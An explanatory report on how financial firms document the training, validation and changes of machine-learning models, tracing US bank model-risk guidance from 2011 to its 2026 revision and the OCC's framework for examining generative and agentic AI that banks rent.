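# Training records for machine-learning models in finance, and their lessons for frontier AI

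## What a training record contains and who uses it

A training record is the set of documents and files that show how people built a model: the data, code, settings, tests, decisions and approvals. A model, in this sense, is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates or decisions. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, insurers use them to set premiums, and trading firms use them to place orders. For decades, financial regulators have asked these firms to document how they build, test and change their models. They ask because of model risk, the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Model risk management is a firm's system for developing, checking, approving, listing and monitoring its models. More recently, governments have begun to ask for comparable documents from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable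 general-purpose AI models.

### A loan-default model and its record

Suppose a bank that makes personal loans wants to estimate each applicant's chance of default, defined here as falling 90 days behind on payments within a year. The bank has several years of past loans and knows how each one turned out. In February 2026, its analysts use some of these loans to train a model. They run a program that looks for patterns in income, debts and payment history that separate the borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. The program stores what it finds as several hundred small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions whose answers add up to a score. The analysts then test the model on loans left out of training, a second team checks their work, and a manager approves the model. In March the bank deploys it to score real applicants. Six months later, new borrowers are missing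 more payments than the bank expected, so it trains a second version.

The record of the first version might read like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the chance of default on personal loans up to $40,000; not for mortgages |
| Data source and snapshot | 412,000 loans made from 2022 to 2024, copied from the loan ledger on January 31, 2026 and stored unchanged |
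| Exclusions | 9,300 fraud cases and 14,700 loans with a payment holiday, with the reasons |
| Code version | The exact version of the bank's program and of every software library it uses |
| Settings and random seed | 600 trees, at most four questions deep, each built from a random 80% of the training loans; seed 4127 |
| Rejected alternatives | A simpler regression (less accurate) and a neural network (no more accurate, harder to explain) |
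| Test results | On loans from late 2024, held back from training, the defaulter got the worse score in 78% of defaulter–repayer pairs |
| Known limits | Few self-employed borrowers; no recession in the data |
| Approver | Head of retail credit risk, March 2, 2026, after the second team's report |
| Retraining trigger | Missed first payments a fifth above the expected level for two months running |

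Official lists are much the same. The EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, includes an example record in the annex to its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). The record covers the business purpose, the staff involved, the preparation of the data, the exact software libraries and the reasons for choosing one type of algorithm over others. EIOPA offers it as an illustration, not a requirement. The entries about reasons are the most important for a firm to keep. An analyst can read the number of trees from the old code, but may not be able to tell from it why somebody dropped the payment-holiday loans, which are the loans most likely to show how borrowers behave in hard times.

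People confuse the training record with several other documents, including the log of outputs that a bank keeps once the model is in use. The log records who applied, what score the model gave and what the bank decided, while the training record shows how the model came to produce such scores. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, treats the two separately. Earnest must list the algorithms, training and test data, parameters, dates of use and fair-lending test results of each underwriting model. It must also keep, for every applicant, the inputs, the prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision, the price and the later repayment history.

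The settlement calls the first of these lists an "inventory", although much of its content belongs to a training record. A model inventory usually contains less detail. It lists a firm's models, with their purpose, owner, status and validation dates. In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, wants the inventory to include models under development and retired models, and to help the firm see which models feed into others. Our bank's inventory would give the loan model a line or two and point to the full file. A public summary contains even less, and its readers have no right to see the files behind it, so they cannot tell what its writer left out.

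### Drift, recalibration and retraining

The problem in September is drift, which means that a model loses accuracy because the world has changed while the model's file has stayed the same. The bank may have started advertising to younger borrowers, who were rare in the training data. Or the applicants may be the same as before, but rents have gone up and an income that used to cover the loan payments no longer does.

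One remedy is recalibration, which means re-estimating a model's parameters on newer data without changing its design. The loan model turns its score *s* into a probability of default with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose 5% of loans made in 2025 defaulted, where the model had forecast 4%. The odds of default were then 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 24, higher by a factor of about 1.26. Analysts can roughly correct the forecasts by adding the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.23, to every score, so a 10% forecast becomes 12.3%. This leaves the ranking of applicants unchanged, so it can't correct a model that has begun to rank people wrongly.

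That requires retraining, in which the bank runs the learning process again on new data or with new settings and gets a new version of the model. The questions in every tree may change, so the bank has to review nearly every entry in the table and can't rely on the old test results to judge the new version. A recalibration like the one above needs a much shorter entry, with the new data, the added number and a check of the result.

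The bank may also have to repeat the validation, which checks whether a model is sound and fit for its use. This depends on whether the applicable rule counts the change as material, meaning large enough to require new testing, approval or notification. Changes that each look too small to report can add up to a large one. For models that recalibrate themselves, the Prudential Regulation Authority therefore expects firms to test for material change over a period of time, and to compare the outputs before and after the change with what actually happened. US supervisors leave more of the decision to the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has banks consider whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model when its performance declines.

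### What it takes to reproduce a model

The code and inputs of an ordinary program, such as one that computes interest, determine its output. A learning program's code determines only how it searches for patterns, so the resulting model also depends on the data and, in most modern methods, on chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) illustrates this with credit scores. If a lender trained the same kind of model many times, one applicant would get a range of scores. The lender never sees this range because it picks one trained model, which gives the same applicant the same score every time.

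Training the loan model involves chance because each tree is built from a random 80% of the loans. Neural networks have more sources of randomness. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (2026) lists the shuffling of the data, the starting values of the network's weights, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. A computer normally produces its "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number, called the seed, so anyone with the seed can repeat the draws. In *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a software framework for scientific machine learning, the user supplies one whole number and the software derives every other seed from it by fixed rules. Two runs with the same data, parameters and seed then select the same variables and make the same predictions.

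Even so, a rerun on another machine may give slightly different results, because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, each step rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 101. Graphics chips split long sums among many processors and may add the parts in a different order each time, and over millions of steps the differences can grow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reviews engineers' progress in making training repeatable. One team recorded and replayed the random draws, patched the unstable hardware operations, and reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. According to the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training library, training can be repeatable on one platform and one release, but there is no general guarantee across types of chip or versions of the software.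 For large language models the main obstacle is cost, since few people can pay for a second training run just to check the first.

To rebuild the loan model, analysts need the data snapshot, the code, the library versions, the settings, the seed and a note of the hardware. Explaining a past decision takes less. If an applicant complains about a refusal, the bank can run the applicant's data through the saved model and get the same score without retraining. Analysts rebuild the model to check the record itself. If they follow the record and get a clearly different model, the record is incomplete or wrong.

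*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports an experiment with sets of 20 models that varied in their input features, training settings and seeds. Models of similar quality gave different predictions for the same individuals, and changing only the seeds, the common practice in research, understated the disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports more reassuringly that similarly accurate models of prison inmates' risk of reoffending could agree substantially more than in the theoretical worst case. That study used interpretable models and no loan data, so it does not settle how much lenders' models would disagree. The choice of model probably matters most for applicants near the cut-off, where a small change in score flips the decision. The 2024 result also suggests that a bank which records its seed but not the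 alternatives it rejected is leaving out the more important information.

Supervisors differ on how detailed they want training records to be. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects documentation that would let an independent expert replicate the parameter estimates and results. EIOPA asks for records that make the data and methods reproducible and traceable, in proportion to the risk. In its example, firms need to keep the full training data, settings and seeds only for high-impact uses, and can take other measures if keeping them is too burdensome, as long as someone can still audit the model.

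### Who reads the record

The first readers of a training record are the model's developers, often because the colleague who built the first version has left. They need working code and a history of what failed, so that they don't repeat a failed approach such as a neural network.

Validators, preferably people who did not build the model, need its data and assumptions, not just a report of good test results, so that they can challenge the developers' conclusions with their own tests. For instance, they might check how the 78% changes if the payment-holiday loans are put back in. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to work independently of the developers and to have enough standing in the firm to report bad news to the board.

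An internal auditor mostly checks whether the firm followed its own procedures, and so cares about dates and names, such as whether the approver signed before the model went live. External auditors are involved because models also produce figures used in the accounts, such as estimates of loan losses. At least once a year, British banks should have a report on how well they manage the models behind their financial reporting, ready in time for the external auditor to plan the audit.

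Supervisors, the public authorities that examine financial firms, need to be able to request the file and follow it without the developers' help. Courts and prosecutors are the last to use it, sometimes years later, to find out who decided what and when. A gap in the record can itself become an allegation, as in the Earnest case. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the lender's own policy required written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending policy, and that the compliance officer never received one. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without a lawsuit.

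### Guidance, binding rules and confidential examination

What these readers can insist on depends on whether the duty comes from a regulation, which binds the firm, or from supervisory guidance, which sets out what a supervisor considers good practice and is not binding. Under a Federal Reserve rule (Federal Register, 2021), the Fed's examiners will not criticize a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they may cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. US guidance on bank models, first issued in 2011 and rewritten in 2026, is non-binding. A bank that ignores it risks supervisory action only if its poor handling of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

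That second route narrowed in November 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, had issued a joint rule in August. It took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarizes the rule. Examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism, only over an actual violation of law or over an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or could put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The two agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The Federal Reserve didn't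 join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). If our bank had never written down why it excluded the payment-holiday loans, an OCC examiner could probably offer no more than an informal "supervisory observation", and the bank could decide whether to act on it.

Other regimes mix the two forms. EU law requires insurers to keep adequate and orderly records, and EIOPA has given non-binding advice on what that could mean for AI. The British principles are expectations, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarifies that once a bank gets permission to use its own models for capital requirements, it has 12 months to meet them. Earnest's duties are binding and quite detailed, but they apply only to that company. For example, it must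 keep the documentation of each algorithmic lending decision for four years.

Examination also differs from disclosure, because a supervisor may read the whole training record while the public learns nothing about it. The Federal Reserve's definition of confidential supervisory information, in the eCFR's *§ 261.2 Definitions*, covers examination reports and correspondence with the supervisor. It also covers copies of the bank's own business documents in the Federal Reserve's files, but not the documents the bank keeps itself, as long as they reveal nothing about the examination. Supervisors can therefore ask for trade secrets that no firm would publish. Confidentiality also means that outsiders seldom learn whether anyone read the record or corrected anything because of it, and most of the public evidence comes from enforcement cases and failures.

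Four tests make it possible to compare duties as unlike as a British supervisory statement, a settlement with one lender and the European rules for trading algorithms, which rely on a change log, a dated list of changes that names who made and who approved each one:

1. What does the firm record? "Adequate documentation" leaves the firm to decide. A duty to keep the data snapshot, the exclusions and the reasons does not.
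2. What triggers an update? The answer may be a date, a fall in accuracy, any retraining at all, or only a change that the firm itself judges to be material.
3. Who checks the record? A colleague of the developers, an independent validator and a supervisor with the power to demand the files will not find the same errors.
4. What follows if the record is missing? The consequence may be a fine, a refusal to approve the model or a formal criticism. It may also be nothing, until the model fails and someone asks for the file.

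## US bank guidance from 2011 to 2026

On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a 21-page document that set the pattern for how American banks recorded their models for the next 15 years. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, which is its Federal Reserve number. Its OCC number is 2011-12. The OCC had already published advice on credit scoring models in 1997 and on validation in 2000. The 2011 guidance went further and covered everything a bank does with a model, from the first design to retirement. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text that leaves much more to the banks.

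The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly, as any method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be entirely expert judgment, as long as the output was quantitative. The loan-default model clearly meets this definition, and a spreadsheet in which an analyst forecasts next year's deposits might too.

### What developers should write down

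The agencies wanted developers to begin by stating the model's purpose. Developers should then document the model's theory and logic and support them with published research and sound industry practice. In the file, they should also explain the mathematics, numerical techniques and approximations, including their merits and limits, and compare the model with other approaches. For the loan-default model, developers would explain why the bank chose decision trees over the regression and the neural network.

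Developers often use proxies, which are stand-ins for things they can't observe directly. If our bank doesn't know what applicants pay in rent, it might use the average rent in their neighborhood. Under the guidance, developers were also to identify, justify and document every proxy. Where the data did not represent the bank's own customers, they were to track the mismatch so that users would know about it. The shortage of self-employed borrowers in the loan data is one such mismatch.

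Records of testing should include the purpose and design of the tests as well as the results. The agencies wanted developers to try extreme inputs and unlikely market conditions to find where a model stops working, and to look at any other models that depend on its output. If our bank uses its default forecasts to decide how much money to set aside for losses, an error in the forecasts will distort the reserves. Managers sometimes adjust a model's results by judgment, for instance by raising every forecast because they expect a recession, and the records needed to include these adjustments too.

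The agencies said that once a model was in use, only approved people should be able to alter its code, and the bank should make sure that "all changes are logged and can be audited". They didn't list what each log entry should contain. They said banks should also document overrides, the cases in which staff used their own judgment instead of the model's output. If overrides were frequent, or regularly turned out better than the model, the model often needed revision.

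The inventory was to cover models in use, under development and recently retired. For each model, the agencies suggested listing its purpose, its inputs and their sources, any restrictions on use, the date of the last update, exceptions to the bank's policy, the people responsible, and past and planned validation dates. They didn't explain why retired models belong on the list, but a plausible reason is that a bank may hold loans for years after it retires the model used to approve them.

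All this documentation had to be detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. The Prudential Regulation Authority's standard is stricter, since an independent expert should be able to replicate the results. The American agencies set no period for keeping records and did not mention data snapshots or random seeds. A bank could therefore meet the 2011 standard without keeping enough information to rebuild the model.

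The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that documentation takes time and effort, and that people who know a model well may not appreciate its value. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as the validator, the examiner or the analyst who later takes over the model. The agencies therefore said banks should give developers incentives to write complete documentation, and make them responsible for it while they are building the model. They left the form of these incentives to the banks.

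### Effective challenge

The central idea of the 2011 guidance is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by objective and informed people who can find its limits and get it changed. The agencies thought this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the volume of new loans has little incentive to object to the loan-default model. One who has never worked with decision trees may miss errors in a model that uses them. Even a competent and disinterested validator cannot get a model changed if the head of lending is free to ignore the report.

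The agencies said validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in whether it is judged valid. Developers could do some of the validation work, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks. Separate reporting lines could support validators' independence, but the agencies wanted it judged by actions and outcomes. One sign of validators' influence would be a pattern of the bank changing models, or how it used them, because of validation. The bank's records are the natural place to look for such changes. If they show no objection to any model in five years, the validators are probably not challenging much.

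Complaints from a model's users can be useful, but they are a poor substitute for validation because users are less likely to question a result that favors them. A lending department, for example, will quickly notice if the model turns away good customers, but may not object if it approves too many bad ones. The Federal Reserve and OCC added that validation is an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic and the data may show no sign of stress.

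The guidance also called for risk-control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, so that challenge had a practical effect. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. Internal auditors should then check the whole arrangement, including whether the inventory was complete and validations took place on time. Auditors who had done validation work should not take part in that assessment.

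### Annual reviews and changed models

Banks were to review each model at least once a year to decide whether it was working as intended and whether the existing validation was still enough. This review could be brief and simply confirm the earlier work. Banks were also to carry out a full validation at "some fixed interval" of their choosing. Some people evidently confused the annual review with a full validation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, refers to a 2025 clarification that community banks did not have to validate their models every year.

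The agencies also expected a bank to validate a redeveloped model, or one with a material change in structure or technique, before using it. Recalibration needed only an independent review. The agencies did not define "material" or discuss retraining by name, so it is unclear which check the second version of the loan-default model needs. It uses the same technique as the first version, but every tree may be different. A cautious bank would treat this as redevelopment and validate the new version, while another might call it an adjustment to new data and only review it.

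In either case the agencies recommended what they called parallel outcomes analysis. The bank runs the old and new versions side by side and checks both sets of forecasts against what borrowers do. If the new version is no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. With loans, the bank must wait a year to know who defaulted. The agencies suggested using early-warning measures in the meantime, and missed first payments would work well here.

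### Guidance that examiners treated as law

The 2011 guidance was not legally binding, but banks could reasonably have thought it was. In its cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve wrote that all banking organizations "should ensure" that their internal policies were consistent with the guidance. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 text did not state that it was unenforceable, and its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it.

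The OCC then turned the guidance into instructions for examiners in *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet in its examination handbook. The booklet is more than 100 pages long, about five times the length of the guidance. About 50 of those pages contain examination procedures, including a 19-page questionnaire on internal controls. The OCC told examiners to consider each bank's circumstances, but a bank that knows its examiner has a questionnaire will want an answer to every question, whether or not it matters for the bank's own models.

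The law firm Davis Polk argues that examiners long treated the 2011 guidance "as if it carried the force of law". *If It Walks Like a Duck*, an article hosted by the law firm Hunton, more broadly accuses bank regulators of issuing rules "masquerading" as guidance, and so avoiding the public comment and cost-benefit analysis that a real rule requires. Law firms that advise banks have an interest in this argument, but the OCC's long questionnaire makes it believable.

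The dispute reached the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, in 2019. Senator Thom Tillis asked whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve had never sent SR 11-7 to Congress. GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that it was a rule. With a few exceptions, the act covers any agency statement that applies generally, has future effect and sets out law or policy. It exempts internal procedures that don't substantially affect outsiders, but GAO found that this exemption did not apply because the guidance could lead banks to change how they run their core business.

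The Federal Reserve had answered that its letters were not binding. GAO accepted this but held that it made no difference, because Congress had meant the Congressional Review Act to cover non-binding guidance too. The opinion therefore establishes only that Congress should have had the chance to review SR 11-7, not that the guidance was binding. Congress could now overturn the guidance within 60 legislative days, as the ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2019) explained. *The Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that Congress treats the publication of such an opinion in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the rule. Congress first overturned an agency action this way in 2018, but it did not overturn SR 11-7.

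In 2021, the Federal Reserve adopted a rule that examiners should not criticize banks for non-compliance with guidance. If Davis Polk's account also holds for the years after 2021, examiners' habits changed more slowly than the rules did.

### How banks applied it

The best public evidence on daily practice comes from surveys, in which banks report on themselves. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, carried out its latest survey shortly before the new guidance appeared. In 89% of institutions, the team responsible for model risk reported to an independent control group, such as the risk management department, but only 54% of respondents thought their institution did very or extremely well at understanding why independence matters.

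In the survey, more than three-quarters of institutions reviewed their highest-risk models every year, and about as many gave those models a full independent validation at least every two years. 68% of respondents said that the annual reviews sometimes led to a new validation. Only 40% said that their institution would respond to a severe enough result by stopping use of the model until it had fixed the problem. The 2011 guidance allowed continued use under very tight constraints, so the other 60% may still have been following it. The survey suggests that many validators could more easily delay or restrict a model than stop it.

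Respondents at banks of all sizes said they had too few staff. Asked what kept them from validating more, 69% named cost and 55% named a lack of talent. The RMA, an association of bank risk managers, found the same 69% for cost in a 2024 survey of 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. Their institutions had an average of 175 models, split about evenly between high, moderate and low risk. As a rough estimate from the two surveys combined, a bank with 175 models would have about 58 high-risk models and would need to do 29 full validations a year to validate each of them every two years. It would also have to do the annual reviews and all the work on the other 117 models.

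*Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study of 44 banks by the trade publication Risk.net, found inventories of 25 to 74 models at some banks and 2,500 to 4,999 at one of the largest American banks. Model risk teams were taking on more work, much of it related to AI, with no more resources. Some validations probably run late as a result, but the figures don't show how many or how late.

The same study found that banks generally validated their models thoroughly before deployment, but many had no documented plan for what to do if one of their most important models failed. This weakness matters more for safety than a late review. In the 2011 guidance, regulators had asked for procedures for responding to problems that appear in use. Fifteen years later, even some large lenders still dealt with breaches of a model's limits case by case.

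### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies kept the general structure of the old guidance, including effective challenge, but removed much of the detail. The new guidance no longer covers some models, including generative ones. For the models it still covers, the main differences are these.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce estimates | A "complex" method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories; simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules, with no such theory behind it, do not count |
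| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or the OCC; generally above $1 billion in assets at the FDIC from 2017 | "Most relevant" above $30 billion; may matter for smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year, with full validation at a fixed interval | No set frequency |
| Validation before first use | Expected; if the bank lacks the data for it, it documents the gap and tells users | Generally expected, but an urgent business need can justify earlier use with suitable controls |
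| Changed models | Validation of material changes and all redevelopment; independent review of recalibration | No general trigger; the frequency and scope of changes influence when the bank validates |
| Validators' independence | Generally no role in building or using the model and no stake in the verdict; advice on pay and reporting lines | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity"; the rigor of the review counts for more than the organization chart |
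| Inventory | Models in use, under development and recently retired, with a list of suggested entries | A "common industry practice" for models in use or under development; enough information to understand the risks |
| Code changes | Only by approved people, with a log of all changes | Not mentioned |
| Documentation | About 300 words; enough detail for people unfamiliar with the model | 44 words; helps with continuity, with tracking recommendations and exceptions, and with fixing models |

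The $30 billion threshold appears to match the OCC's own cutoff for community banks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. A bank above that threshold sorts its models by materiality, which depends on a model's purpose and how much business relies on it. For a model it considers immaterial, the bank may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

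The new passage on documentation is two sentences long and sets no standard for what a reader should be able to learn from the file. Some duty to record reasons remains, because validators are still supposed to assess and document the main modeling choices, the assumptions and the selection of data. But the guidance now treats this work as part of validation, and it omits the earlier passages about developers' responsibility and incentives. A bank could therefore leave its developers' notes thin and have the validator reconstruct their reasons months later. This is a less reliable way to get an accurate record, since the developers may have moved on or forgotten why they dropped the payment-holiday loans.

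The agencies also stated that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote keeps the exception for violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. The statement added little legally, because the agencies' rules on guidance, which the footnote cites, already said much the same. It matters more as a message to examiners. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve had warned its examiners against "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" that pose no material risk to a bank. Under the Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), an update issued two weeks after the new guidance, staff are to continually consider whether their work fits the "overall shift in direction and posture". The OCC and the FDIC adopted a narrower definition of an unsafe or unsound practice in August, so the footnote's exception now covers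 less than it seems to.

### The arguments over the revision

One argument for the change is cost. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes heavy spending under the old guidance on periodic validation, documentation standards and organizational structures. It also reports that, according to the industry and the OCC, people were applying the guidance more prescriptively than the agencies intended, especially at community banks. The OCC's clarification on annual validation supports this second point.

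In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, another part of the Risk.net study, banks complain that they use scarce resources to validate models of limited importance. ProSight found that more than half of its respondents reviewed even their lower-risk models every 12 months. According to Davis Polk, many people thought the 2011 guidance was too prescriptive, yet unclear in key areas.

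Another argument is that validation slows the adoption of better models. If a bank must validate a new model before using it and has too few validators, it will keep the old one longer, even when the old one has started to fail. The agencies' exception for urgent business needs would help in such a case. It is unclear how much delay the 2011 guidance caused. The staffing surveys make a backlog likely, but a backlog caused by too few validators is also a reason to hire more.

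In March, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported that risk managers feared the United States was replacing supervisors with internal auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. The 2011 guidance had addressed a version of this problem by keeping auditors who validate models from judging the overall system. Internal auditors are also bank employees and can't order the bank to do anything.

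In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senator warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. The demand was about supervisory criticism in general rather than the model guidance, but it also applies to model records, because weak records often do no harm until the model fails.

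Even supporters of flexibility think it makes explanations more important. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* (SR 26-2 is the Federal Reserve's number for the new guidance) concludes that more now depends on a bank's ability to explain and defend its choices. A bank that stops reviewing a model because it considers the model immaterial should have a written record showing why, but the agencies have just made it less likely that anyone will ask for one.

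The case for relief is strong for minor models but weaker for the change log and the documentation standard. Banks' most specific complaints are about validating models that don't matter much, and the agencies could have dealt with those by letting banks sort their models by materiality. For the most material models, they could have kept the log and the requirement that an unfamiliar reader be able to follow the documentation. The largest banks will presumably keep doing both for those models anyway. Removing the requirements is more likely to matter at a bank that is short of staff and has never seen much point in documentation, which is the situation the 2011 guidance addressed in its discussion of incentives.

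Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the agencies adopted the new guidance, like the old, without public notice and comment. Banks prefer the new text, but their lawyers had criticized this procedure when the agencies used it for the old one. *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence* reports that most banks in the Risk.net study expect scrutiny of model risk to ease in America and tighten in Europe, so international banks may have to keep the fuller records anyway.

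### What nobody outside the agencies can check

Neither side has much evidence about results. Useful evidence would include how often examiners found poor records, how many banks then improved them, and whether banks with good records lost less money through faulty models. The 2021 handbook shows what examiners were supposed to ask, but their findings are in examination reports, which are confidential. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes that the OCC had not even published its internal manual on matters requiring attention until August 2026.

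Formal enforcement orders are public, but agencies reserve them for serious cases, so they reveal little about an ordinary bank that was criticized and quietly fixed the problem. They also can't show the failures that good records prevented. JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 brought the bank's model records into public view, but the losses came only a year after the guidance, and one case can't establish whether the guidance worked at other banks.

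Agency researchers could use examination files to compare model errors and losses between groups of banks that the guidance treated differently, and publish the totals without naming any bank. The FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance six years after the other two agencies, so for a time only some banks were under it. Since April 2026, the $30 billion line has separated otherwise similar banks. The comparison would be imperfect because banks under the FDIC tend to be smaller, and a bank just below the new line may keep its old procedures for years. But it would be better evidence than surveys in which banks assess themselves.

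## Generative models that banks buy from AI companies

The loan-default model was trained on data from few self-employed borrowers, so suppose the bank leaves those applicants to its loan officers and rents a large language model to help the officers. The language model reads an applicant's tax returns and invoices and writes a one-page summary with an estimate of yearly income. A loan officer reads the summary and makes the decision. The bank sends the documents to the AI company's computers and gets text back, so it never has a copy of the language model.

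The April 2026 guidance covers the loan-default model but not the rented generative model. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies excluded generative models, which produce text, code or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending a payment. The only reason they gave was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them.

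This boundary depends on the type of technology, regardless of how the bank uses it. The guidance would apply to a complex statistical model that estimates income, but not to a language model that produces the same number for the same loan officer. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves.

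The agencies had grounds for caution. In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC listed among the problems with advanced AI a lack of explainability and validation methods that the industry is still developing. But according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC also thought banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The exclusion may therefore matter more each year.

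OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) promised that the agencies would ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December. The OCC had also withdrawn its 2021 handbook booklet on models and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, so its examiners no longer had their old questions to work from.

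PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a June Reuters report that regulators had nonetheless begun to raise AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

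### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued its own framework with a bulletin called *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC took this term from a recent executive order and uses it for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term is therefore not limited to machines that outperform people at everything. The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

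The framework guides examiners and sets no expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks may well do so anyway. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework gives them an idea of what examiners may consider.

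Examiners are less likely to treat the framework as law than they were to treat the 2011 guidance that way. The framework's sixteen components take up only about ten pages, and it appeared two days after the OCC's stricter test for formal criticism took effect.

Unlike the April guidance, the framework starts from consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Five of the framework's sixteen components bear most directly on records: model risk management, data governance, third-party risk, testing, and documentation and auditability.

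| Component | What an examiner may consider |
|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted use | What the system is for, who may use it, what data it may reach and when a person should step in |
| Risk classification | How serious an error would be, whether the bank could reverse it and how much the system does alone |
| Human control | Whether a person approves each output first, or monitors the system and can intervene |
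| Governance and accountability | Named executives and owners, a complete inventory and approval at important stages |
| Privacy | How the bank and its vendor use, keep and delete personal data |
| Compliance | Whether the system's speed or opacity makes a violation of existing law harder to notice |
| Operational resilience | How the bank would detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it |
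| Cybersecurity | What an attacker could do with the system's permissions and tools |
| Performance monitoring | Average performance, and rare events that could cause material harm |
| Internal audit and independent challenge | Evidence that the controls still work |
| Reporting and transparency | Internal reports on important uses, changes and incidents, and any notices that laws or contracts require |

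The OCC considers some of the usual principles of model risk management instructive for generative models too, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to how it uses the model. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the reasons for adapting it include how fast the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same question, and whether the bank relies on a vendor or on a continuously updated model. These reasons could support opposite conclusions. One bank might test a frequently updated model every month, while another might decide that a full validation is pointless because the model will soon change again.

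The data governance component covers the quality, origin and representativeness of data, as well as access and retention. It also covers new data the system creates, such as prompts, outputs and logs. For the income summaries, the bank can say little about the origin of the text that trained the model, but it can keep everything it sent to the model and everything it got back. So the bank's file on a rented model will consist mostly of records of use, with little about the model's training.

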